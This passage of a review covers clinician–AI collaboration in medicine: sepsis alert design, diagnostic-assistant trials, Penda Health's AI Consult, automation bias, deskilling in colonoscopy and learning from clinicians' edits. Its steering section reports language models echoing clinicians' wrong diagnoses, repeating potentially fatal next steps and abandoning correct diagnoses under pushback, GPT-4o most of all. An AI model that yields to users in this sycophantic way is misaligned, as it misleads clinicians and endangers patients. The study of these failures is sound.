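The trial cannshow how much this synthesis contributed, because every group that had the AI's opinion also had access to the synthesis. AI-first physicians saw the table only if they asked for it, and in 10% of AI-second cases the AI failed to produce it. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary language model found no significant benefit. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, and a facilitator showed everyone in the new trial how to paste in the whole case. Familiarity and better input could account for part of the gain.

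A synthesis can introduce errors. One physician noticed that the AI had reported a fever, although the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. The physician pointed this out and the AI corrected itself. Within-case feedback worked as intended here, but it depended on someone checking the AI's account against the original case. A link from each statement to the entry it came from would make that check quicker.

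*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) examines what clinicians do when they can inspect the reasons for a prediction they disagree with. The system, AICare, estimates the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients, or of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. It plots the risk from visit to visit, lists the measurements that contribute most, and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five without. The researchers deliberately included cases the model had got wrong.

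The clinicians' response depended on whether the model's reasons made medical sense. One kidney physician, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the model's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to consult the literature. A chief physician distrusted the model when it gave high importance to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where that contradicted accepted knowledge. Another lost trust when the written summary flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none.

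In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians also inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones, although only three of the 12 were junior. Zhu and colleagues worry that junior clinicians may treat the display as a finished conclusion.

Clinicians' confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale when they used AICare. Among the eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers compared, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the display made clinicians more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate. A hospital that asked staff only whether they found the explanations helpful would miss this.

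AICare is still a one-way system. Clinicians can examine a prediction from several angles, but they cannot change an input to get a new prediction. Zhu and colleagues plan to add this feature. One resident complained that the model could not detect swelling or subtle changes in a patient's mental state. The sepsis tool has a field for confusion, which closes this kind of gap.

### Who asks the questions

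After the synthesis, Everett and colleagues' AI invited the physician to discuss the case. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians typed only the case and their own answers, but all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's. Three of the 27 physicians in the AI-first group also typed only the case and their own answers. A nurse with several patients is even less likely to take up an open invitation to talk than these volunteers, who had an hour set aside.

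A specific question from the tool is easier to answer, provided it does not come too often. Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose rules for deciding when a tool should ask one:

- If the tool is uncertain and a relevant input is missing, it requests that input.
- If nothing is missing and the model's reasons are stable, it tells the clinician that more tests will not settle the matter.
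- If it needs a trend and has too few measurements, it waits and estimates again.
- If its uncertainty, weighted by the seriousness of the decision, exceeds a set limit, it leaves the judgement to the clinician.
- If its advice conflicts with a mandatory protocol, it withholds the advice, unless the calculated risk is high enough to refer the conflict to a supervising clinician.

Nobody has yet tested these proposed rules on patients, and each hospital would have to set the limits for its own wards. The last rule is the most doubtful because, although withholding advice avoids a distracting alert, the clinician never learns of the disagreement. The first rule is more useful, and SepsisLab's ranking of missing laboratory tests already works in a similar way.

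A question can sometimes replace an alert. The fictional hospital could keep its alert threshold at 15% and ask the nurse about confusion in patients whose predicted risk is between 5% and 15%. Per 1,000 admissions, this would require short answers about 62 patients, five with sepsis and 57 without. If confusion is a good sign of sepsis in these patients, the tool would raise an alert for some of the five and few of the 57.

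### Several rounds under set limits

A longer conversation gives the AI more chances to help, but also more chances to talk a clinician out of a correct diagnosis. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the user sets limits on harm and missed help in advance. The clinician and the AI exchange lists of possible diagnoses along with their messages. In the version the researchers tested, harm means that the AI leaves out a correct diagnosis that was on the clinician's current list, and missed help means that the correct diagnosis is on neither list at the end.

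1. The clinician lists the diagnoses that seem possible and can add a message.
2. The AI estimates a probability for every diagnosis, using the case and the conversation so far, and returns its own list. It applies one cut-off to diagnoses on the clinician's list and another to the rest.
3. The clinician revises the list, asks or answers questions, and either continues or stops.
4. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the software checks for both kinds of error and adjusts the cut-offs for the next case.

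Suppose the surgical patient's doctor lists sepsis and dehydration. The AI keeps a listed diagnosis if its probability is at least 10% and adds an unlisted one if its probability is at least 30%.

| Diagnosis | On the doctor's list? | AI's probability | Cut-off | On the AI's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Yes | 35% | 10% | Yes |
| Dehydration | Yes | 5% | 10% | No |
| Clot in the lung | No | 45% | 30% | Yes |
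| Drug reaction | No | 15% | 30% | No |

The AI asks whether either leg is swollen. The doctor replies that the legs are normal but the wound is red and the patient is newly confused, and changes the list to sepsis and a clot. The AI now puts sepsis at 75% and a clot at 12%, and keeps both on the list. The doctor ends the exchange and treats for sepsis.

The AI has made neither error if the reference diagnosis is sepsis, but both if it is dehydration, because it dropped a correct diagnosis in the first round and neither list included it at the end. With a harm limit of 5% and an adjustment step of 0.1, the harm error (dropping the correct diagnosis) lowers the cut-off for listed diagnoses from 10% to 0.5%, so in the next case the AI keeps almost everything the doctor lists. A case without a harm error raises the cut-off by only half a percentage point, so undoing one error takes 19 such cases.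 This keeps the error rate to about one in 20.

The formal guarantee is that after *T* cases, the share with a harm error is at most the chosen limit plus (1 + η)/(η*T*), where η is the adjustment step. With a limit of 5% and a step of 0.1, the maximum is 6.1% after 1,000 cases and 16% after 100. After ten cases it is above 100%, so the guarantee has no effect. The same formula applies to missed help. The guarantee works because each error lowers the cut-off. Once the cut-off reaches zero, the AI keeps every diagnosis on the clinician's list and cannot make another harm error until the cut-off rises. This holds for any mix of patients, however the clinician behaves and however poor the AI's probabilities are.

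That is a strong result, but it covers less than a hospital might assume. It does not limit the length of the AI's list, so an AI that listed every known disease would satisfy both limits. Both limits apply to the average over all cases, so the errors could all fall on one group of patients. If doctors finish without the correct diagnosis in 8% of cases, even an AI that never helps them satisfies a 10% limit on missed help. The method also relies on having the correct diagnosis before the next case begins, whereas the sepsis team settles it days later.

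The medical test used two language models and no physicians. GPT-4o-mini played the clinician and another model played the AI, and each saw different information from synthetic patient records. The error rates settled near their limits, and stricter limits changed the simulated clinician's final answers in the intended direction. Noorani and colleagues also recruited 50 people online, who estimated the number of shapes in a picture after seeing it for a second. Under one setting, participants gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the AI's list had left it out, and 5% of the time when the list had included it. People evidently respond to such lists, but estimating the number of shapes in a picture is very different from diagnosing a patient.

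### Alerts only when something looks wrong

Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya had to call up the first version of AI Consult, a decision support tool, themselves, and they used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that checks the record in the background each time the clinician finishes a section such as the notes, diagnosis or medication. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

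The clinician can then leave the record as it is or change it, and a change triggers a new check. The revised record serves as the clinician's reply, so the exchange happens without a chat. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (July 2026), a Nairobi clinician described a yellow alert that led her to check a baby's heart. A specialist later confirmed the problem.

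Much of the design work went into timing. Penda first considered running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was still coming. It set the alert levels mainly by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs brought a red alert, but gaps in the patient's history were treated more leniently because early versions had raised too many alerts about them.

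Clinicians often left the problems that the tool flagged unresolved. Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for half of its clinicians, checking their records without showing them the results. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts finished only slightly fewer visits with a red warning outstanding than those who didn't. Penda then brought in coaching and colleagues who championed the tool, and showed clinicians how their rates of outstanding red warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell substantially. But aiming for a lower rate rewards clinicians for agreeing with the tool even when it is wrong, which could encourage automation bias.

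Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with the tool and 18,990 to clinicians without it. (Their abstract gives a total of 39,849, which is 270 more than the sum of these two groups.) Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant.

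These figures need some caution because OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also saw only the records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without improving the care.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues supports that caution, since better notes did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The trial also found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%.

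So most of the advice was sound, but much of its value was lost because clinicians often didn't act on it. This may be partly because the trial, unlike Penda's earlier campaign, added no incentives to follow the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a separate review of the tool, reports that risks in the clinician's original notes were fully removed in only 8% of encounters. Even if clinicians had followed more of the advice, the main result might not have changed much, because treatment rarely failed in either group.

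### When the exchange ends and who decides

In the Everett trial and at Penda, the clinician ended the exchange and made the decision. Everett and colleagues required physicians to choose whether to revise or keep their answers after reading the AI's opinion. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave the record unchanged.

Ending the exchange is harder when a tool keeps running. During testing at Penda, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, often of unfinished notes, which could produce a run of inappropriate pop-ups. The engineers fixed this by changing the tool so that an acknowledgement no longer triggered a check. The sepsis tool has a similar weakness, since an alert that the nurse dismisses can return at the next check. The hospital could let the nurse silence the alert for four hours by giving a reason for dismissing it, unless a new result arrives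 or the risk rises by ten points. The time limit matters because a patient can deteriorate without anyone entering new information.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when the exchange lowers the estimated risk. Suppose the nurse records that another patient is not confused, and his estimated risk falls from 18% to 12%. The alert disappears, but she may still be worried about something the form has no field for. She should be able to call the doctor anyway, and the doctor should not treat the 12% as a reason to stay away.

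## Keeping the clinician's judgement and the AI's judgement independent

Suppose the fictional hospital also gives its doctors a language model that lists possible diagnoses. The doctor on the surgical ward types in the case, adds "I think this is sepsis", and the model puts sepsis first. How much this should reassure the doctor depends on what the model would have listed without that remark.

A model's agreement with a doctor can be weaker evidence if the model has already read the doctor's opinion. As an invented example, suppose doctors suspect sepsis in a group of patients and half of them have it. Working from the record alone, the model ranks sepsis first for 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, so its agreement raises the probability of sepsis from 50% to 89%. After reading the doctor's opinion, it ranks sepsis first for 95% of those who have it and 60% of those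 who don't. Its agreement then raises the probability only to 61%, though the doctor sees the same result on the screen.

The model can also influence the doctor, who may settle on sepsis only after seeing it at the top of its list.

### When clinicians follow the AI

Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each drop comes from losing good advice, since these figures compare correct suggestions with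 wrong ones, not with unaided reading. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. Still, experience clearly reduced the effect, though it did not remove it.

A tool can also mislead clinicians when it raises no alert. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a nurse with a sepsis tool is in the same position whenever a patient looks unwell and no alert appears.

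In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. Warning clinicians about AI errors may not be enough to protect their judgement. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, wrong suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm somewhat. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check.

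Clinicians who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

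In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these, so committing to it first gave only partial protection. The citations made a large difference:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
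| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But it also put physicians at risk of accepting a wrong answer in the few cases where a source seemed to support one. The table does not establish that the citations caused the changes, because physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously.

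### When the AI follows the clinician

Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. After the trial, they checked whether it had done so by comparing a sample of 58 AI responses, half from each group, with the three diagnoses a physician had given for the same case. All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of responses when the AI had received only the case, and in 48% when it had also received the physician's answers. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

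The 3% matters as much as the 48%, because it shows how often physician and AI would have agreed completely anyway. The analysis was unplanned and used only two of the trial's cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. The gap also makes the AI's table of who had proposed each diagnosis less reliable. For physicians who had answered first, "both" could mean that the AI had repeated their diagnosis.

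*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) counts such repetition as content steering only where it goes beyond what the AI would have produced alone. Steering is related to sycophancy, in which a model tells users they are right whether or not they are. A doctor can notice open agreement and discount it, but steered content is harder to spot because it appears in what looks like a separate analysis.

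Steering also differs from a justified change of output. The nurse's entry about new confusion should change the result, because it gives the tool a fact about the patient that it lacked. The doctor's opinion that the patient has sepsis may also carry some information, since the doctor has examined him, but the doctor already has that information and gains nothing by getting it back from the AI. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a nurse who suspects sepsis may look harder for confusion.

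Lopez and colleagues measured steering on a larger scale by testing eight language models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. In each setting, the model answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received a list of diagnoses and next steps drawn from the journal's expert discussion. In the third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

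When the model was given the expert list, its output included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, with an increase in all 21 settings. Some of this gain came from the model repeating the right answer from the list, and the study design cannot separate repetition from better reasoning. Either way, the gain is less useful than it looks, because a clinician who supplied that list already had the right diagnosis in mind.

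With the misleading list, the right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, while GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. The average loss is much smaller than the average gain, but it occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs a second opinion.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had used a World Health Organization scale to grade 246 of the poor next steps by the harm they could do. The first four rows of the table give the share of these steps that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers. The last row counts only steps that appeared in more than half of the answers.

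| | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59% | 49% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39% | 34% | 31% | 11% |
| Average of all 21 settings | 58% | 55% | 41% | 32% |
| Average, in more than half of answers | 22% | 23% | 10% | 5% |

A doctor who asks once would see fewer harmful steps than the first four rows suggest. Some of the harmful steps in those rows would also have appeared without any prompting from a clinician. For Gemini 3 Pro, the overlap with the harmful list rose by at most half a percentage point per answer compared with the model working alone, so the clinician's steering explains very little of the result in its row. For GPT-4o, the overlap rose by 34 points.

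Journal cases are unusually hard, and the lists were tidier than what doctors type in practice. Lopez and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4o the answers that physicians had entered in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of outputs containing at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%, so untidy input from real physicians also steered the model. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be harder to steer, but the differences between models are a good reason for a hospital to test whichever one it plans to use.

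### What happens when the two disagree

Lopez and colleagues also continued the conversation after the model had chosen a final diagnosis. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. An ideal partner would always switch to the right diagnosis and never to the wrong one.

| | Wrong at first, switched to the right diagnosis | Right at first, switched to the wrong diagnosis |
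|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

Clinicians learned almost nothing when GPT-4o changed its diagnosis, because the model switched whichever way they argued. Even when the alternative was a diagnosis that no expert would have considered, it gave up the right one 79% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning usually kept its answer, so its first opinion is more useful, but arguing with it further is less useful. But the two columns come from different cases, and the cases that a stronger model still gets wrong may be the ones where the right diagnosis is hardest to defend.

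The effect of giving reasons differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the right diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one and 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned it less often with an explanation (43%) than without one (74%). A doctor who has learned how one model responds to argument could therefore badly misjudge how its replacement will respond.

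### How a hospital can measure steering

A hospital can copy the basic method with its own past cases. It needs cases with a reference diagnosis and a record of what the clinician thought before seeing any AI output. It then runs each case through the AI in three versions:

1. The record alone.
2. The record plus any new findings that the clinician entered, such as confusion or a red wound.
3. The record, the findings, and the clinician's diagnosis and plan.

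The change from the first version to the second is mostly justified updating, and the change from the second to the third is steering. The hospital should run every version several times, because language models give different answers to identical questions and it could mistake that variation for steering if it compared only a single pair of runs.

The results need to be split by whether the clinician was right. Suppose the fictional hospital tests 100 cases and counts how often the AI's list includes the right diagnosis.

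| | Clinician right (70 cases) | Clinician wrong (30 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the record and findings | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| AI also sees the clinician's opinion | 68 | 13 | 81 |

When the AI sees the clinician's opinion, it gets seven more cases right in total, as the last column shows. It gains 12 cases that the clinician had already diagnosed correctly (on the left), but the number of clinicians' errors it could help to catch falls from 18 to 13. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the worse arrangement.

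The sepsis score is fairly safe from this kind of steering because its form has a field for confusion but none for the clinician's opinion that the patient has sepsis. Clinicians can introduce that opinion through free text.

### Four safeguards, in order

For a language model that takes free text, the hospital could use this procedure:

1. The clinician records an opinion, and the software separately asks the AI for one, before either sees the other's.
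2. When the clinician's opinion then goes to the AI for comparison, the software attaches a statement that it may be wrong.
3. The software asks the AI several times and keeps only the advice that recurs in most answers.
4. If clinician and AI still disagree about something that would change treatment, a third person decides.

The first step is the most reliable protection against steering, since an opinion the model has not received cannot influence its answer. Everett and colleagues tried to get the same result with an instruction, but the overlap figures show that it failed. Separate queries add little work, but the clinician's own answer takes time. Physicians in that trial who answered first and followed the procedure took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first. An extra minute and a half is a lot on a night shift, so the ward might ask clinicians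 only for the most likely diagnosis, and skip even that in an emergency. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever someone combines the two opinions. The AI's first list should therefore stay on the screen, unedited, beside any later synthesis.

The second step takes very little effort. In the steering experiments, the misleading list had cut GPT-5's rate of including the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's list reversed the drop. It also worked for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rates had fallen less. The experiments also tested telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, with and without the first sentence. Under these prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that recurred in most answers fell from 24% to about 1%. The prompts were less reliable against the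 most dangerous advice. GPT-5 had repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and with the prompts it still repeated between 37% and 52%.

Lopez and colleagues sensibly recommend asking clinicians to flag their uncertainty, but a clinician who is confidently wrong will not flag anything. In the experiments, the sentence accompanied both good and bad lists, and the good lists still helped. This suggests that the software can attach the sentence every time, however confident the clinician feels.

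The third step filters out advice that the model gives only occasionally. Keeping only next steps that recurred in more than half of 20 answers cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, as the harm table shows. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. Running 20 queries would still cost only about 80 US cents per patient, based on the four cents per patient that AI Consult cost in Kenya. A more serious limit is that answers from one model are not independent, so the filter keeps harmful steps that the model repeats consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

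Having the model reason more before each answer is an alternative to querying it repeatedly. For GPT-5, this reduced the damage done by misleading lists from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 improved similarly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no clear pattern.

Evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from breast screening. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak, 2026) describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which the AI's reading counted only if it agreed with the first radiologist's. A second radiologist read the rest. Performance did not decline, and second readings fell by up to 87%. In a study of routine screening, an arbitrator reviewed the cases of women whom two radiologists had cleared but the AI had flagged. The reviews found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers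 per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

A third person is harder to arrange on a ward, where someone senior has to be available by phone and treatment may not be able to wait. The hospital can limit referrals to disagreements that would change the patient's care in the next few hours. The third person should form a view before learning what the clinician and the AI each concluded, as the second clinicians did in the displacement arrangement that Cabitza and colleagues simulated. Their ECG result is a reason for caution, because a third person who is often wrong can make the decision worse.

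### Loss of skill

These safeguards all assume that the clinician has an independent opinion to record. If clinicians gradually lose the ability to judge without the AI, known as deskilling, they can no longer tell when it is wrong, and keeping the two opinions apart achieves little. Automation bias also keeps clinicians from noticing the AI's errors, but it acts in a single case rather than through a gradual loss of skill.

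The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

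Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the drop may reflect reduced attention more than lost ability.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the workload, could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether they were rushing. The supplementary analysis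 also suggests a change in patients or working conditions. On days with the AI switched on, detection was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before they had the tool. The difference could be due to chance, but AI normally raises detection, and a loss of unaided skill alone would not explain a fall on days when the doctors had help.

The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous growths) found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, but there were too few to rule out a meaningful fall.

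The journal published several replies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, argue that some of the change may be "skill reallocation", in which people practise a part of their job less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts, as they did with calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's markings and never develop a systematic search of their own. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needs proper trials.

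A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
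|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the tool. After the tool was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss remains possible. Three of the six had declined and three had improved. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

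Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians may instead never have come to depend on the tool, since it did not improve their results. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the tool was introduced. This fits less well with a temporary loss during exposure, although ordinary learning over three years could have hidden one.

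The colonoscopy evidence therefore does not establish that AI erodes skill, and the Polish result now looks more like a reason for caution than a basis for planning. It also concerns a visual search task, and none of these studies tested whether doctors who use a language model every day become worse at working out a diagnosis alone, the skill that a two-way exchange depends on most.

### Practice without the AI, and feedback on it

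Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest doing this in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. The advice is sensible but untested, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice alone is enough. After the tool was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, so if AI did cause the fall, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it.

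Doctors may also need to find out how well they did. Colonoscopy makes this fairly easy, because a laboratory examines what the doctor removes, but one doctor's results vary a lot by chance. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 examinations could have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 37%, so a fall of six percentage points could not be distinguished from chance. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase to detect a five-point change in a whole group. A department can therefore use separate audits to check whether its unaided performance is slipping, but an individual doctor seldom can.

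Stored cases with known answers give individual doctors quicker feedback. The hospital could have each doctor judge a set of past cases alone, then show AI advice that is sometimes wrong and let the doctor revise. It could then measure how often doctors adopt right advice after a wrong answer and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice, as Chanda and colleagues did. Sánchez proposes a simple rate of disagreement as a safety indicator, while noting that nobody has yet validated it. That rate is less informative because it could fall for a good reason or a bad one, as with the American radiologists who rejected fewer flags over time.

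On the surgical ward, the sepsis tool could ask for the nurse's own impression in a random tenth of assessments, just before it displays the risk. This would delay the patient's care by no more than a few seconds, and any alert would still appear. Once the team has settled the reference diagnoses, it can show each nurse the patients she and the tool judged differently, including those she judged correctly.

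## Collecting clinicians' corrections and updating the tool from them

The file that lets the fictional hospital show nurses how their judgements turned out can also improve the sepsis tool. But clinicians leave many kinds of trace when they use a tool, most of them for reasons other than correcting it, such as clearing a screen, finishing a note or supporting a bill. Someone has to work out what a trace means before the hospital or the tool's maker learns from it.

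### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Whether the clinician acted against the output | Almost nothing, because software can log it | The advice may have been wrong, or late, or right but unwelcome to the patient |
| Stated reason | Why the clinician did so | A few seconds per case | Busy people pick the first option on the list |
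| Edit to a draft note or image outline | What the clinician wanted instead | Minutes, though often as part of work that someone must do anyway | It mixes corrections with new information and personal taste |
| Rating | Whether the clinician liked the output | One click | People tend to like fluent answers that agree with them |
| Expert review | Whether the output was right, given the record | A quarter of an hour or more per item | Experts disagree, and they see only what someone wrote down |
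| Later test result | What the patient had | Days of waiting, sometimes an extra test | It exists only for patients whom someone tested |

Overrides are the easiest feedback to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose nurses dismiss sepsis alerts for 40 patients in a month. Of these patients, 22 do not have sepsis. Another ten have sepsis, but their doctors have already started antibiotics, so the alerts are correct but late. Five have sepsis but have refused further treatment, and three have sepsis that the nurse has missed. If the tool's maker labels all 40 patients "no sepsis", 18 of the labels are wrong, and the next version learns to give low scores to patients like those 18.

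If clinicians gave their reasons, most of these cases could be told apart. In *From Insights to Interface*, Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype for eye clinics with five ophthalmologists, who could accept or reject suggestions from a simulated AI. One wanted to explain a disagreement, "maybe in one line". The sepsis screen could offer four buttons (not sepsis, already treating, patient declined, other) and an optional line of text. If the text were compulsory, many clinicians would probably type something meaningless, such as a full stop, to get past it.

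### Why clinicians edit

Edits carry more information than overrides because they show what the clinician wanted instead. Many come from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to correct and sign. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched, although the vendor supplied editing data for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Individual physicians changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average. A developer that pooled such edits would learn mostly from the physicians who edited most heavily.

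In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to the review *For the record*. The review also warns that clinicians may find omissions harder to spot than errors. If a clinician leaves a note unedited, the note may therefore be complete, or the clinician may have missed something the software left out.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians in California why they edited notes drafted by Abridge's AI scribe. Seventeen mentioned accuracy, but more mentioned specialty detail (25), billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note more professional and quicker to read (26). One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. That edit lowers the stated certainty although the evidence is the same, and a model trained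 on many such edits would learn to hedge for legal reasons.

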